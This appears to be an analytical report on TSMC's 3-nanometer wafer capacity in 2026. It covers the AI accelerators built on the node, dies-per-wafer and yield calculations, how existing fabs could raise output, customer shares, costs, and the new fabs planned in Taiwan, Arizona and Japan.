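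The fourth-quarter results will also come too early to show whether TSMC reached the target. Wafers started at the beginning of October won't leave the fab until early 2027, so most of the revenue from them will appear in the first-quarter results, which TSMC normally presents in April. Even then, the revenue won't prove that the company reached its reported target, because 180,000 wafers a month at $23,000 each would bring in $12.4 billion a quarter, and TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue had already passed that in the third quarter of 2026.

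The 3-nanometer share could also fall while output grows. TSMC expects revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter, helped by the rapid 2-nanometer ramp. At the midpoint, if wafers make up the same proportion of revenue as in the third quarter, a 3-nanometer share of 29% would bring in as much money as the 33% share did that quarter.

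## Which AI chips use 3-nanometer wafers, and how many do they need?

Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometer wafers, as do parts of AMD's accelerators. These chips take up far more silicon than the phone processors that first filled TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity. A wafer has room for about 640 phone processors but only about 65 of the large dies in a Rubin GPU (a graphics processor adapted for AI), and each GPU needs two. If 70% of the dies work, an extra 30,000 wafers a month could supply at most about 680,000 GPUs a month, though the likely number is much lower.

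### From phones to accelerators

Phone processors are usually the first chips made on a new node, partly because they are small. Early production has many defects, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. At one defect per two square centimeters, the simple yield formula gives a yield of about 61% for a one-square-centimeter phone processor and about 2% for an eight-square-centimeter AI die, which is too low for spare circuits to compensate for.

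Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek took most of the early 3-nanometer wafers, along with Intel, which used the node for PC processors. Nvidia kept its Blackwell generation on 4NP, a version of TSMC's 5-nanometer technology. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe 2026 as the year the main accelerator families moved to 3-nanometer, just as demand for AI computing was growing quickly. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells its own estimates of foundry output.

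TSMC's revenue across all nodes has also shifted from smartphones to high-performance computing (HPC). Smartphones fell from 29% of revenue in 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026, while HPC rose from 58% to 68%, according to the October transcript. When an analyst asked on TSMC's April call which applications justified more 3-nanometer capacity, C.C. Wei answered, "still the HPC AI applications".

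### The products

| Company | Product | 3-nanometer parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU | Two main dies of about 800 square millimeters each (N3P) |
| Nvidia | Vera CPU | One main die near the maximum size, plus smaller dies (N3P) |
| AMD | MI350X accelerator | Computing dies |
| AMD | MI400 accelerator | Supporting dies; the computing dies are 2-nanometer |
| Google, with Broadcom | TPU v7 and v8 | Main dies (N3E for v7) |
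| Amazon | Trainium3 | Main dies (N3P) |
| Meta | MTIA | Main dies, in much lower volumes |
| Broadcom | Tomahawk 6 | Network switch chip |
| Apple | A17 to A19, M3 to M5 | iPhone and Mac processors |

Most of the nodes in the table come from Chiam and colleagues. The evidence is best for Nvidia. Nvidia's technical description of Rubin lists two "reticle limited" dies and 336 billion transistors, but doesn't give the node or the die area. The reticle limit is the largest area a lithography scanner can expose at once, 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the area of each die as around 800 square millimeters, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists the process as TSMC's 3-nanometer.

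Nvidia needs 3-nanometer wafers for much more than GPUs. Each Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switch chips, according to *Vera Rubin*, another SemiAnalysis article (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The Vera CPU has a reticle-sized die. The switch chip, which links the GPUs, is a single large die that is also made on 3-nanometer, according to Chiam and colleagues. Nvidia's newest Ethernet switch and some of the chips that drive the optical cables use the node too. A few parts of the system use other processes. The BlueField-4 network processor, for example, reuses the die of Nvidia's older Grace CPU.

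Rubin will have its full effect on demand for 3-nanometer wafers after 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips that year, which meant that much of its demand was still for 5-nanometer wafers. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will stay on N3P, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). The article, which cites Commercial Times, contradicts rumors of a package with four GPU dies and says TSMC's planned wafer starts are unchanged. Compared with a two-die package, a four-die package would halve the number of accelerators from each wafer, but a customer would need about the same number of wafers for the same total computing power.

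AMD builds its accelerators from many smaller dies and can put each kind on a different node. The MI350X uses 3-nanometer for its computing dies, while the MI400 moves those to 2-nanometer and uses 3-nanometer for the dies that support them. AMD's server processors also use several nodes. In the EPYC 9005 generation, the versions with the most cores have 3-nanometer computing dies and the standard versions have 4-nanometer ones. The next generation, Venice, moves to 2-nanometer. AMD's orders may well have contributed to the August ramp, as the newspaper's sources said, but its newest designs already use 2-nanometer for their computing dies.

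Broadcom uses the node for its own network chips, including Tomahawk 6, and for cloud companies' designs, which it helps turn into chips that TSMC can make. Its largest such project is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). TPU v7 was in production on 3-nanometer during 2025, before Rubin or Trainium3, and Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in 2026 because outside customers such as Anthropic, as well as Google, wanted TPUs. A report of "Broadcom orders" can therefore mean that Google needs more computing capacity.

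Amazon designs its chips, including Trainium3, through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. The first large batches of Trainium3 wafers entered TSMC's fabs in early 2026, to raise output in the second half of the year. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that Annapurna had obtained more 3-nanometer capacity. The August story named only Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so its list of customers was probably incomplete.

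### Dies per wafer

A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimeters and S is the area of one die in square millimeters. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts an allowance for the dies that the round edge cuts off.

For an 800-square-millimeter die on a 300-millimeter wafer:

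1. 70,686 ÷ 800 = 88.4
2. 942.5 ÷ √1,600 = 23.6
3. 88.4 − 23.6 = about 65 dies

For a 100-square-millimeter phone processor, the same steps give 706.9 − 66.6, or about 640 dies per wafer. The large die has eight times the area, but a wafer holds almost ten times as many of the small dies because the edge wastes 27% of the possible positions for the large die and 9% for the small one. Both results are slightly high because the formula leaves out the lanes where the saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer. The true count also depends on the shape of the die.

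We assume that 70% of the large dies work. The simple formula gives only 45% at one defect per ten square centimeters, but spare circuits can close some of that gap. For example, Nvidia prints 91 cores on each Vera die and sells the chip with 88.

At a 70% yield, a wafer produces about 45 good dies, enough for 22 or 23 Rubin GPUs. The increase from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month could supply about 680,000 more GPUs a month once the extra 30,000 wafers are fabricated and packaged. At a 90% yield, the same wafers would make about 17 million phone processors.

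### Why the real number is lower

The 680,000 figure is based on the assumptions that every extra wafer goes to Rubin GPUs and that nothing else in the rack needs 3-nanometer silicon. A rack also has one Vera CPU and one switch chip for every two GPUs. If their main dies are also about 800 square millimeters (an assumption for the switch chip), the rack needs three large dies per GPU instead of two. A complete rack then contains 216 large dies and uses just under five wafers. The table applies this and other changes to the same 30,000 wafers.

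| Assumptions | GPUs per wafer | GPUs from 30,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Two 800-square-millimeter dies per GPU, 70% yield | 22.7 | 680,000 |
| Same, with dies at the full 858-square-millimeter limit | 20.9 | 630,000 |
| Three 800-square-millimeter dies per GPU, 70% yield | 15.1 | 450,000 |
| Two 800-square-millimeter dies per GPU, 45% yield | 14.6 | 440,000 |
| Three 800-square-millimeter dies per GPU, 45% yield | 9.7 | 290,000 |
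| Rate implied by Chiam and colleagues | About 6.4 | About 190,000 |

The last row comes from a different kind of estimate, in which Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if TSMC diverted wafers from phones. They expected phone processors to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and estimated that a quarter of those, about 109,000, could make 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. That is between six and seven GPUs per wafer, less than a third of the number that would fit on one. For TPU v7, their figures imply about 14 chips per wafer.

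The other large dies in the rack can explain part of the gap. Low yields in Rubin's first year could explain more, since these are very large dies in a new design, and packaging can ruin some dies that worked on the wafer. With both changes, the table still shows about ten GPUs per wafer. Getting down to 6.4 with three large dies per GPU would require a yield of around 30%. Chiam and colleagues may also have counted the smaller 3-nanometer dies in the package, or allowed for wafers that enter the fab too late to become GPUs in 2026. Their rate is probably a better guide to Rubin's early output than the geometry is, but it should rise as production matures.

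Memory and packaging also limit how many GPUs can be built. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 680,000 GPUs a month would need 5.4 million stacks. They would also need enough CoWoS packaging capacity to join the parts.

TSMC also counts HBM base dies among the uses of its 3-nanometer node. It hasn't said which memory companies or generations use the node for them, so the base dies in Rubin's memory stacks may not use it. In an accelerator with 3-nanometer base dies, eight of them, each the size of a phone processor, would take up about one-eightieth of a wafer, while two 800-square-millimeter processor dies would take up about one thirty-second. The base dies would thus add around 40% to the accelerator's use of 3-nanometer silicon, before yield losses.

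All of this makes the earlier ramp look smaller when measured in finished chips. Reaching 180,000 wafers a month three months early adds 45,000 wafers. If Nvidia received all of them, they would be enough for about a million Rubin GPUs based on how many dies fit on a wafer, or 290,000 at the rate Chiam and colleagues imply.

### More processors for AI agents

During 2026, Wei described a second source of demand: AI agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching for information, writing a program and running it. In April, he told investors that the move from answering queries to taking actions had caused another increase in the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Processing more tokens takes more computation, and therefore more accelerators.

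By July he was also talking about CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server. He said agentic AI was leading to "a resurgence in the role of CPUs" in AI data centers, according to LSEG's transcript. The accelerator runs the model, but CPUs do much of an agent's other work, such as running the programs it writes. Nvidia designed its Vera CPU with this in mind. The technology site SiliconANGLE says Vera's memory behavior and its handling of branches (the points where a program can take different paths) are what one would expect from a processor for coordinating agents.

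The extra CPUs compete with accelerators for wafers. In a Vera Rubin rack, which has one CPU for every two GPUs, CPUs account for a fifth of the large processor dies, excluding switches. If agents required one CPU for every GPU, that share would rise to a third, and the same number of wafers would supply a sixth fewer GPUs. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers in a way that kept supplies of CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators in balance, but he gave no ratio.

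In October, CPU demand from AI agents still far exceeded supply, according to 东方财富网's summary of TSMC's earnings call, *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲* (2026). The shortage at 3 nanometers may not be as large, because server CPUs use several nodes. Wei said that almost all CPU suppliers across the three main processor architectures, x86, Arm and RISC-V, are TSMC customers, without specifying which process their chips use. Vera is the clearest case of agent-related CPU demand that requires 3-nanometer wafers.

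TSMC's figures for AI revenue include GPUs, custom accelerators and the controller dies for HBM, but not CPUs. Wei explained in April that the company can't tell a CPU for an AI server from one for a conventional server. If agents do shift spending toward CPUs, those figures will increasingly understate what AI contributes to TSMC's business.

### Who gets the wafers

TSMC doesn't publish any customer's share of its 3-nanometer output. Most available estimates cover either product types or changes in one customer's orders.

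| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sohail, from Commercial Times | Late 2025 | Nvidia adding 35,000 wafers a month |
| Chiam and colleagues | 2026 | AI at just under 60% of 3-nanometer output |
| Chiam and colleagues | 2027 | AI at 86% |
| Chen, from supply-chain sources | September 2026 | Nvidia and Apple dominant across TSMC's advanced production and packaging |

The estimate of just under 60% includes accelerators, the CPUs that work with them and network chips. SemiAnalysis published it in March, using its own model of the industry, before the forecast for the end of the year rose to 180,000 wafers a month. Phones and PCs account for most of the remainder. Based on the Economic Daily News figures, total starts would be about 1.9 million wafers in 2026, so the 437,000 for phones would be a little under a quarter, though this share is rough because it mixes two sources. At a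 90% yield, 437,000 wafers would make about 250 million processors of 100 square millimeters, a believable number for the world's more expensive phones.

SemiAnalysis estimates that everything other than AI will get 14% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2027. If TSMC makes 180,000 of these wafers a month all year, that share would be about 300,000 wafers, down from roughly 770,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of the drop to phone companies' existing plans to move to 2-nanometer and part to the shortage.

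Nvidia's share is harder to establish. Sohail relayed a report in November 2025 that Nvidia, rather than Apple, had become the main reason 3-nanometer production was growing. An addition of 35,000 wafers a month would be 22% of the 160,000 that Commercial Times expected by the end of that year, or about 28% of Economic Daily News's lower total. Neither percentage is exactly Nvidia's share, because the 35,000 is an increase and excludes any wafers the company was already buying.

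Chen's report seems to give Apple a larger role than the SemiAnalysis figures do. But it also covers 2-nanometer and packaging, and Apple had reportedly reserved more than half of the initial 2-nanometer capacity. Apple could therefore remain one of TSMC's two dominant customers while its share of 3-nanometer shrinks. There are no comparable figures for Broadcom, AMD and Amazon, only reports that their orders rose. Adding up each customer's wafers could also count some twice, since an estimate might list the same TPU under both Broadcom, which supplies it, and Google, which uses it.

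## How can output rise within months when a fab takes years to build?

TSMC could add 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 because it already had the buildings. C.C. Wei told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp, according to TSMC's transcript. The three 3-nanometer fabs he discussed then won't start production until 2027 or 2028, so any increase before that has to come from existing sites. TSMC can put new tools in clean rooms that still have space, refit 5-nanometer tools, share work with its older lines and get more wafers out of each machine. Together these could plausibly add most of the reported 30,000 wafers a month in one quarter, but several of them would have to go well at the same time.

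TechSoda puts the ramp at two to three years, but the transcript gives one to two years. In July, Wei said a new technology such as A14, which TSMC plans to put into production in 2028, takes five to seven years. That longer period includes developing the process, which TSMC had finished for 3-nanometer by the end of 2022.

### Filling the clean rooms at Fab 18

The slow part of a new fab is the building, with its filtered air, heavy power supply, ultrapure water and chemical pipes. Once a clean room is ready, a phase of the fab can start production with some of its tools. Its output can then rise every month as the rest arrive and pass their test runs.

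Global Semi Research (2026), in *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap*, estimates that a standard phase of Fab 18 in Tainan can process 25,000 wafers a month and takes about a year to fill. The newsletter's figures come from an interview with an industry expert, not from TSMC. In January 2026, phases 7 and 8 were still ramping up.

At that rate, monthly output grows by about 2,100 wafers each month with one phase filling and about 4,200 with two. The second figure is very close to the monthly increase of about 4,000 that the Economic Daily News figures imply for the first half of 2026. The August forecast requires an increase of 10,000 each month from July to September, and two filling phases would cover less than half of that.

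The estimate works less well for the whole site. Global Semi Research multiplies 25,000 wafers a month by eight phases to get 200,000 at 3 nanometers. TSMC also described Fab 18 as having eight phases in 2022, but some of that space was for 5-nanometer production. If these are the same eight phases, the estimate leaves no room for 5-nanometer production, yet TSMC was still converting 5-nanometer tools there in April. Either the newsletter counts the phases differently, or some of the 3-nanometer capacity it counts depends on those conversions.

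Installing new tools in an empty clean room doesn't displace other production, so it is the best option while space lasts. But the tools need trained staff, and Global Semi Research expects a worker shortage and the priority given to 2-nanometer to delay some later 3-nanometer phases until 2028.

### Getting the tools sooner

In April, Wei said TSMC was trying to "pull in all the equipment as we can". When an analyst asked whether the company would build more clean-room space, he said it was speeding up both construction and tool purchases, and added, "we want the pulling forward of our forecasted schedule". That remark, made more than three months before the August story, is the closest TSMC came to confirming it. But Wei was describing an aim, and he didn't give a month or a target number of wafers.

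Earlier deliveries could produce a gain of the reported size without changing the final number of tools. If a tool arrives in May instead of August and installation takes as long as planned, it can process customers' wafers three months sooner. But all the tools the line needs have to arrive early, because an etching tool that comes in May adds no output if the line still lacks a scanner.

In July, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said TSMC prepared its capacity with tool suppliers well in advance. "We do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans," he told investors, according to LSEG's transcript. By October he called equipment supply tight, according to the Chinese transcript in 张, but kept the spending budget unchanged. Both statements can be true if TSMC had already secured the tools in its plan, though tight supply would still make it harder to bring further deliveries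 forward.

TSMC's capital expenditure gives a rough idea of the timing. It was $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. The second-quarter peak is consistent with tools arriving in time for an autumn increase, but it is weak evidence because the totals include buildings and every other node, and TSMC may pay for a tool some time before or after it arrives. To reach its full-year budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion to $23.4 billion in the fourth quarter. Most tools bought with that money would arrive too late for wafers started in early October.

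Installing a tool for 3-nanometer production may make it unavailable for 2-nanometer production. Global Semi Research says the equipment for the two nodes is so compatible that TSMC could switch some planned 3-nanometer phases to 2-nanometer. According to the August reports, both nodes were growing quickly, which suggests that TSMC was getting more tools overall and not just moving them between the two nodes.

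### Converting 5-nanometer tools

Much of the equipment in a 5-nanometer line can also make 3-nanometer wafers. Cleaning tools, furnaces, implanters and many deposition and inspection tools do similar work on both nodes, though switching usually requires new settings and sometimes new parts. The wide upper layers of wiring are also similar. The transistors and the finest wiring just above them differ most, and these layers need more extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at 3 nanometers.

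TSMC doesn't publish a full list of EUV layers, but unofficial industry counts are about 14 for N5, 19 for N3E and 25 for the first version of N3. N3P should be close to N3E because it is an optical shrink of that process. The table uses an assumed rate of 1,500 wafer exposures a day for each EUV scanner, or 45,000 a month. Each wafer needs one exposure for every EUV layer.

| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Scanners for 30,000 wafers a month |
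|---|---|---|
| N7 (original version) | 0 | 0 |
| N5 | About 14 | About 9 |
| N3E | About 19 | About 13 |
| N3 (first version) | About 25 | About 17 |

A 5-nanometer line that switches to N3E without new scanners can therefore make only 14/19, or 74%, as many wafers. To get 30,000 N3E wafers a month this way, TSMC would have to give up about 41,000 5-nanometer wafers. With three or four more scanners, it could make the same number of N3E wafers by giving up only 30,000.

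Tools also make nothing while engineers convert and test them. Customers may want to check chips from the altered line before accepting large volumes, since small differences between machines can affect how a chip performs. TSMC can limit the disruption by converting a few tools at a time.

Some of the lost 5-nanometer wafers would have become Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so a conversion could mean fewer Blackwell GPUs and more Rubin GPUs. This tradeoff should get easier as Nvidia's orders move to Rubin.

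TSMC's accounts don't yet show a clear loss of 5-nanometer output. The 5-nanometer share of wafer revenue fell, but revenue from those chips was about $11 billion in both the first and third quarters. Higher prices could have offset a drop in the number of wafers, and tools converted over the summer would affect sales only months later. But a very large conversion early in the year would probably have reduced 5-nanometer revenue by the third quarter.

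Wei has confirmed the conversions on all three earnings calls since April without saying how many tools TSMC is converting. In April he said the conversions were in Tainan, and in July and October he said only that they were in Taiwan. Global Semi Research describes another refit at Fab 15B in central Taiwan, where TSMC planned to install 3-nanometer equipment in part of the existing space. The project would use the fab's current staff and clean room to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year.

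If Fab 15B was already making 3-nanometer wafers by mid-2026, it might account for some of the gap of 10,000 to 25,000 wafers a month between the two newspapers' estimates. But TSMC hasn't confirmed the project, and its timing is unclear in Global Semi Research, which counts the extra 25,000 both in a possible total for the end of 2026 and as growth in 2027.

### Sharing work among the nodes

TSMC can also run some production steps on another line without converting it. Wei calls this flexible capacity support among the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer nodes. In October, Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) described this sharing of lines and the 5-nanometer conversions as ways to support 3-nanometer demand until the new fabs open.

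Suppose a 3-nanometer line has enough scanners for 27,000 wafers a month but can add the upper wiring to only 25,000. If a 5-nanometer line does the wiring for the other 2,000, output rises from 25,000 to 27,000. More help with the wiring wouldn't raise it further, because the scanners would then be the limit.

According to Global Semi Research, 5- and 3-nanometer production share some equipment for the "backend processes", probably the wiring, so some orders have moved to Fab 15B from other fabs. Original 7-nanometer lines can help with wiring and other steps that don't use EUV, but they can't relieve a shortage of EUV scanners.

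Once the process is approved on both lines, sharing can start sooner than a full conversion. It also displaces little other production when the second line has idle tools. According to the newsletter, Fab 15B ran at about 70% of capacity for a long time but was full by early 2026, producing 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day, or roughly 135,000 to 150,000 a month. At 70%, it would have had spare capacity for 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. With that slack gone, any tool time Fab 15B gives to 3-nanometer wafers reduces its other production.

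TSMC is also closing two old fabs, Fab 2 and Fab 5, and plans to use their space to support leading-edge products. This probably didn't add any 3-nanometer wafers in 2026. The old equipment handles 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and "support" could mean packaging.

### More wafers from each tool

TSMC can raise output without new equipment by shortening repairs, speeding up individual steps and using fewer test wafers. These improvements spread from fab to fab and don't reduce production elsewhere, but each one is small. At 150,000 wafers a month, a 2% gain adds 3,000 wafers a month.

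To raise output, TSMC has to add capacity at the step that limits the line. A faster furnace doesn't help if wafers are waiting for a scanner. Wei said in July that TSMC moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, whether in the fab or in packaging. One extra machine at the bottleneck can raise the whole line's output until the next-slowest step becomes the limit.

Running the machines harder also makes wafers wait longer. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

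u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that a machine is busy. At 90% the result is 9, and at 95% it is 19. Output rises by less than 6% while the wait roughly doubles. A real fab schedules its work better than this model assumes, but the problem is similar. If TSMC starts more wafers than its slowest tools can handle, monthly starts go up at once and finished wafers come out later.

### Do the gains add up to 30,000?

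This table uses the estimates above for a rough test of the August forecast. It assumes that the phases at Fab 18 and the refit at Fab 15B fill at a steady pace from July to September, and that TSMC gets 2% more wafers from its existing tools.

| Source of the increase | Extra wafers a month by early October |
|---|---|
| Phases 7 and 8 at Fab 18 | 12,500 |
| Refit at Fab 15B | 6,250 |
| Higher productivity | 3,000 |
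| Left for tool conversions, node sharing and earlier deliveries | 8,250 |
| Total | 30,000 |

The other methods could plausibly supply the remaining 8,250 wafers, so the forecast is possible but demanding. Phases 7 and 8 were already ramping in January and may have been nearly full by summer, in which case they would have added much less. The Fab 15B project might also have started late. Without it, the other methods would have to supply 14,500 wafers.

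The target is much easier to reach from a higher starting point. If TSMC had reached 150,000 by the start of April, the phases and the refit alone could have added 37,500 by October. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter. From the middle of that range, phases 7 and 8 would be enough to bring capacity to 180,000 three months later.

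The next increase would also depend heavily on existing buildings. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites a forecast in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News of 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. The new Tainan fab is due to start production in the first half of 2027, so it could supply only a small part of the additional 30,000. 정 also reports that TSMC had recently shared its 2027 expansion plans with suppliers, which would explain how outsiders could know about a target. However, United Daily News belongs to the same group as Economic Daily News, so its forecast is not clearly independent.

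### What 30,000 more wafers cost

Morgan Stanley estimates that 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity cost about $300 million. At that price, capacity for another 30,000 costs

30 × $300 million = $9 billion

Thirteen EUV scanners, at an assumed $200 million each, would account for $2.6 billion of the $9 billion. That total is about a fifth of what TSMC planned to spend on advanced processes in 2026, though TSMC may have made some of the payments in 2025. The cost per wafer is probably rising too. Wei gave higher tool prices as one reason for raising the 2026 budget.

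Converted capacity should cost much less because TSMC already owns the building and most of the tools. It still has to buy extra scanners and replace equipment that can't meet 3-nanometer requirements. If TSMC could reuse a hypothetical 60% of the equipment by value, the $9 billion would fall to $3.6 billion.

But the conversion reduces 5-nanometer sales. The comparison below assumes that a 3-nanometer wafer sells for $20,000 and a 5-nanometer wafer for $15,000, and that each 3-nanometer wafer made with converted capacity replaces one 5-nanometer wafer.

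| For 30,000 wafers a month | New tools in an empty clean room | Converted 5-nanometer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | $9.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Added 3-nanometer sales a year | $7.2 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Lost 5-nanometer sales a year | None | $5.4 billion |
| Net increase in sales a year | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

At these prices, conversion costs 60% less but adds 75% less revenue. Conversion makes more sense when clean-room space or new tools are scarce, or when 5-nanometer orders are about to fall. TSMC kept converting tools while 5-nanometer sales were still strong, which suggests that a shortage of space, equipment or both was limiting its expansion.

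### More chips without more wafers

These methods can all work without changing the yield. A higher yield also increases the output of good dies, but it doesn't appear in figures for capacity or wafer starts. At a yield of 70%, going from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month produces 20% more good dies. Raising the yield to 84% at 150,000 wafers a month would have the same effect.

Large AI chips gain the most from fewer defects. In the simple yield formula, cutting defects from 0.10 to 0.077 per square centimeter raises the yield of an eight-square-centimeter die from about 45% to 54%, which is 20% more good dies. The same cut gives only about 2% more good one-square-centimeter phone processors, because most of those already work.

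A fast expansion can temporarily lower yield, the share of dies that work. New and converted tools may cause more defects until engineers have adjusted them, so the first extra wafers may contain fewer good dies than those from an established line. If the yield on 30,000 new wafers were 60% while the other 150,000 stayed at 70%, the 20% increase in wafers would produce about 17% more good dies.

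## What will the new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan add, and when?

TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs will add few wafers before 2028. In April 2026 the company announced three of them, in Tainan, Arizona and Kumamoto, Japan, and in October it added a second in Tainan. When full, the four could start roughly 86,000 wafers a month, almost half the 180,000 forecast for late 2026. But by a rough calculation, they would add only about 97,000 wafers in all of 2027. Taiwan would still have around nine-tenths of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity at the end of 2028.

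| Fab | Production date given in April 2026 | Latest date | Estimated wafers a month when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 | 25,000 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 30,000 |
| Tainan, second new fab | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 | 25,000 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 2028 | December 2028 | 6,000 (first stage) |

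TSMC gave the dates, except for the month for Kumamoto, which the Japanese press reported. Only Kumamoto's capacity figure is part of an official plan.

### Two more fabs in Tainan

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target. C.C. Wei told investors in April that demand for AI chips justified an exception, according to TSMC's transcript. TSMC is adding the first new fab to the existing cluster in the Tainan Science Park, and Wei said in October that it was on schedule, as 张 reports.

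He announced the second Tainan fab on the same October call. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, sees the decision as a sign of confidence that strong demand for AI chips will last for years. Production is due 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is surprisingly soon because construction usually takes two to three years. TSMC may have begun preparing the site earlier, or may be using a building planned for another node.

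TSMC hasn't said how many wafers either fab will process. The 25,000 wafers in the table is Global Semi Research's estimate for a standard phase of the Tainan site, so a fab with two phases would process twice as many.

TSMC pays for both fabs from its own capital budget. Taiwan's government provides the land through the state-run science park and gives a tax credit worth 5% of spending on advanced production equipment. Morgan Stanley puts the cost at $300 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. At that rate, each fab would need $7.5 billion of tools, and the credit would be worth at most $375 million per fab.

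### Arizona's second fab

In May 2020, TSMC planned a single 5-nanometer fab in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month starting in 2024. In December 2022 it added a second fab, for 3-nanometer production in 2026. In 2024 it delayed that start to 2028. By January 2026 the building was complete and TSMC had brought the start forward to the second half of 2027, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

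*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first tools for the second Arizona fab would arrive in the fourth quarter. In October, Wei said installation was under way and production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives the same quarter. On December 4, EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) still gave 2027 as the start of production.

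The capacity estimate for the second Arizona fab is based on TSMC's December 2022 statement that its first two fabs there would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. Subtracting the 20,000 a month planned for the first fab leaves about 30,000 for the second. TSMC has changed its plans for the site several times since then, and the real figure could easily be higher.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona fabs. A federal tax credit may be worth more than the grants. It covers 35% of qualifying investment that enters service from 2026, so $20 billion of such spending would earn TSMC $7 billion.

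### Kumamoto's change of plan

TSMC first intended the second Kumamoto fab for older nodes. In February 2024, it planned to start production there by the end of 2027. The fab would process 48,000 wafers a month at 6 to 12 nanometers, according to CNA, and TSMC also planned to make 40-nanometer chips there. In January 2026, with construction already under way, Wei said only that the choice of technology depended on customers' needs and market conditions. TSMC announced the switch to 3-nanometer chips a month later.

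On October 16 Japan's economy ministry approved the new plan, under which TSMC will make the first 3-nanometer chips produced in Japan. The approved capacity is 6,000 wafers a month, an eighth of the earlier number. The ministry attributed the cut to the move to higher-performance products. It has approved only a first stage, and TSMC intends to expand the fab later if Japan provides more support.

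The Asahi Shimbun, cited by CNA, attributes the switch to growing AI demand. TSMC's accounts fit that explanation. Revenue from 7-nanometer chips was roughly $4 billion in both the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while 3-nanometer revenue grew by about 60%. A large new fab for 6- to 12-nanometer chips would have served a part of the business that wasn't growing. TSMC has also dropped plans to make 12- to 16-nanometer chips at its first Kumamoto fab, which will now process 45,000 wafers a month at 22 to 28 nanometers.

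TSMC's use of land in Taiwan probably mattered too. Wei said in April that the company gives its newest node priority there because a node's production has to stay close to research and development in its early years. By 2028, that priority will apply more to 2-nanometer and A14 than to 3-nanometer, which engineers can move abroad more easily.

A magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto on July 28, 2026, but TSMC said the next day that construction of the second fab had resumed. In October Wei still expected volume production in 2028. The Nikkei newspaper puts the start in December 2028, a year later than originally planned. Wafers started that month won't come out until spring 2029.

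Japan hasn't decided how much to subsidize the new project, but the ministry has included money for it in its fiscal 2027 budget request. The government had planned to give the original project 732 billion yen, or $4.9 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. According to Nikkei, the final capacity depends on the subsidy. At Morgan Stanley's rate, tools for 6,000 wafers a month cost about $1.8 billion, so a subsidy of the old size would make more sense for a larger fab, even after allowing for the building and higher costs in Japan.

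### What the fabs add in 2027 and 2028

A new fab fills gradually, so wafer starts in the table are assumed to rise from zero in a straight line. The rise takes one year in Tainan and Kumamoto, in line with Global Semi Research's estimate for a Tainan phase. In Arizona it takes two years, the upper end of Wei's range, because the site has never made 3-nanometer chips.

| Fab | Assumed start | Wafers started in 2027 | Wafers started in 2028 |
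|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | April 2027 | 84,000 | 291,000 |
| Arizona, second fab | Mid-August 2027 | 13,000 | 158,000 |
| Tainan, second new fab | April 2028 | 0 | 84,000 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | December 2028 | 0 | A few hundred |
| Total | | 97,000 | 533,000 |

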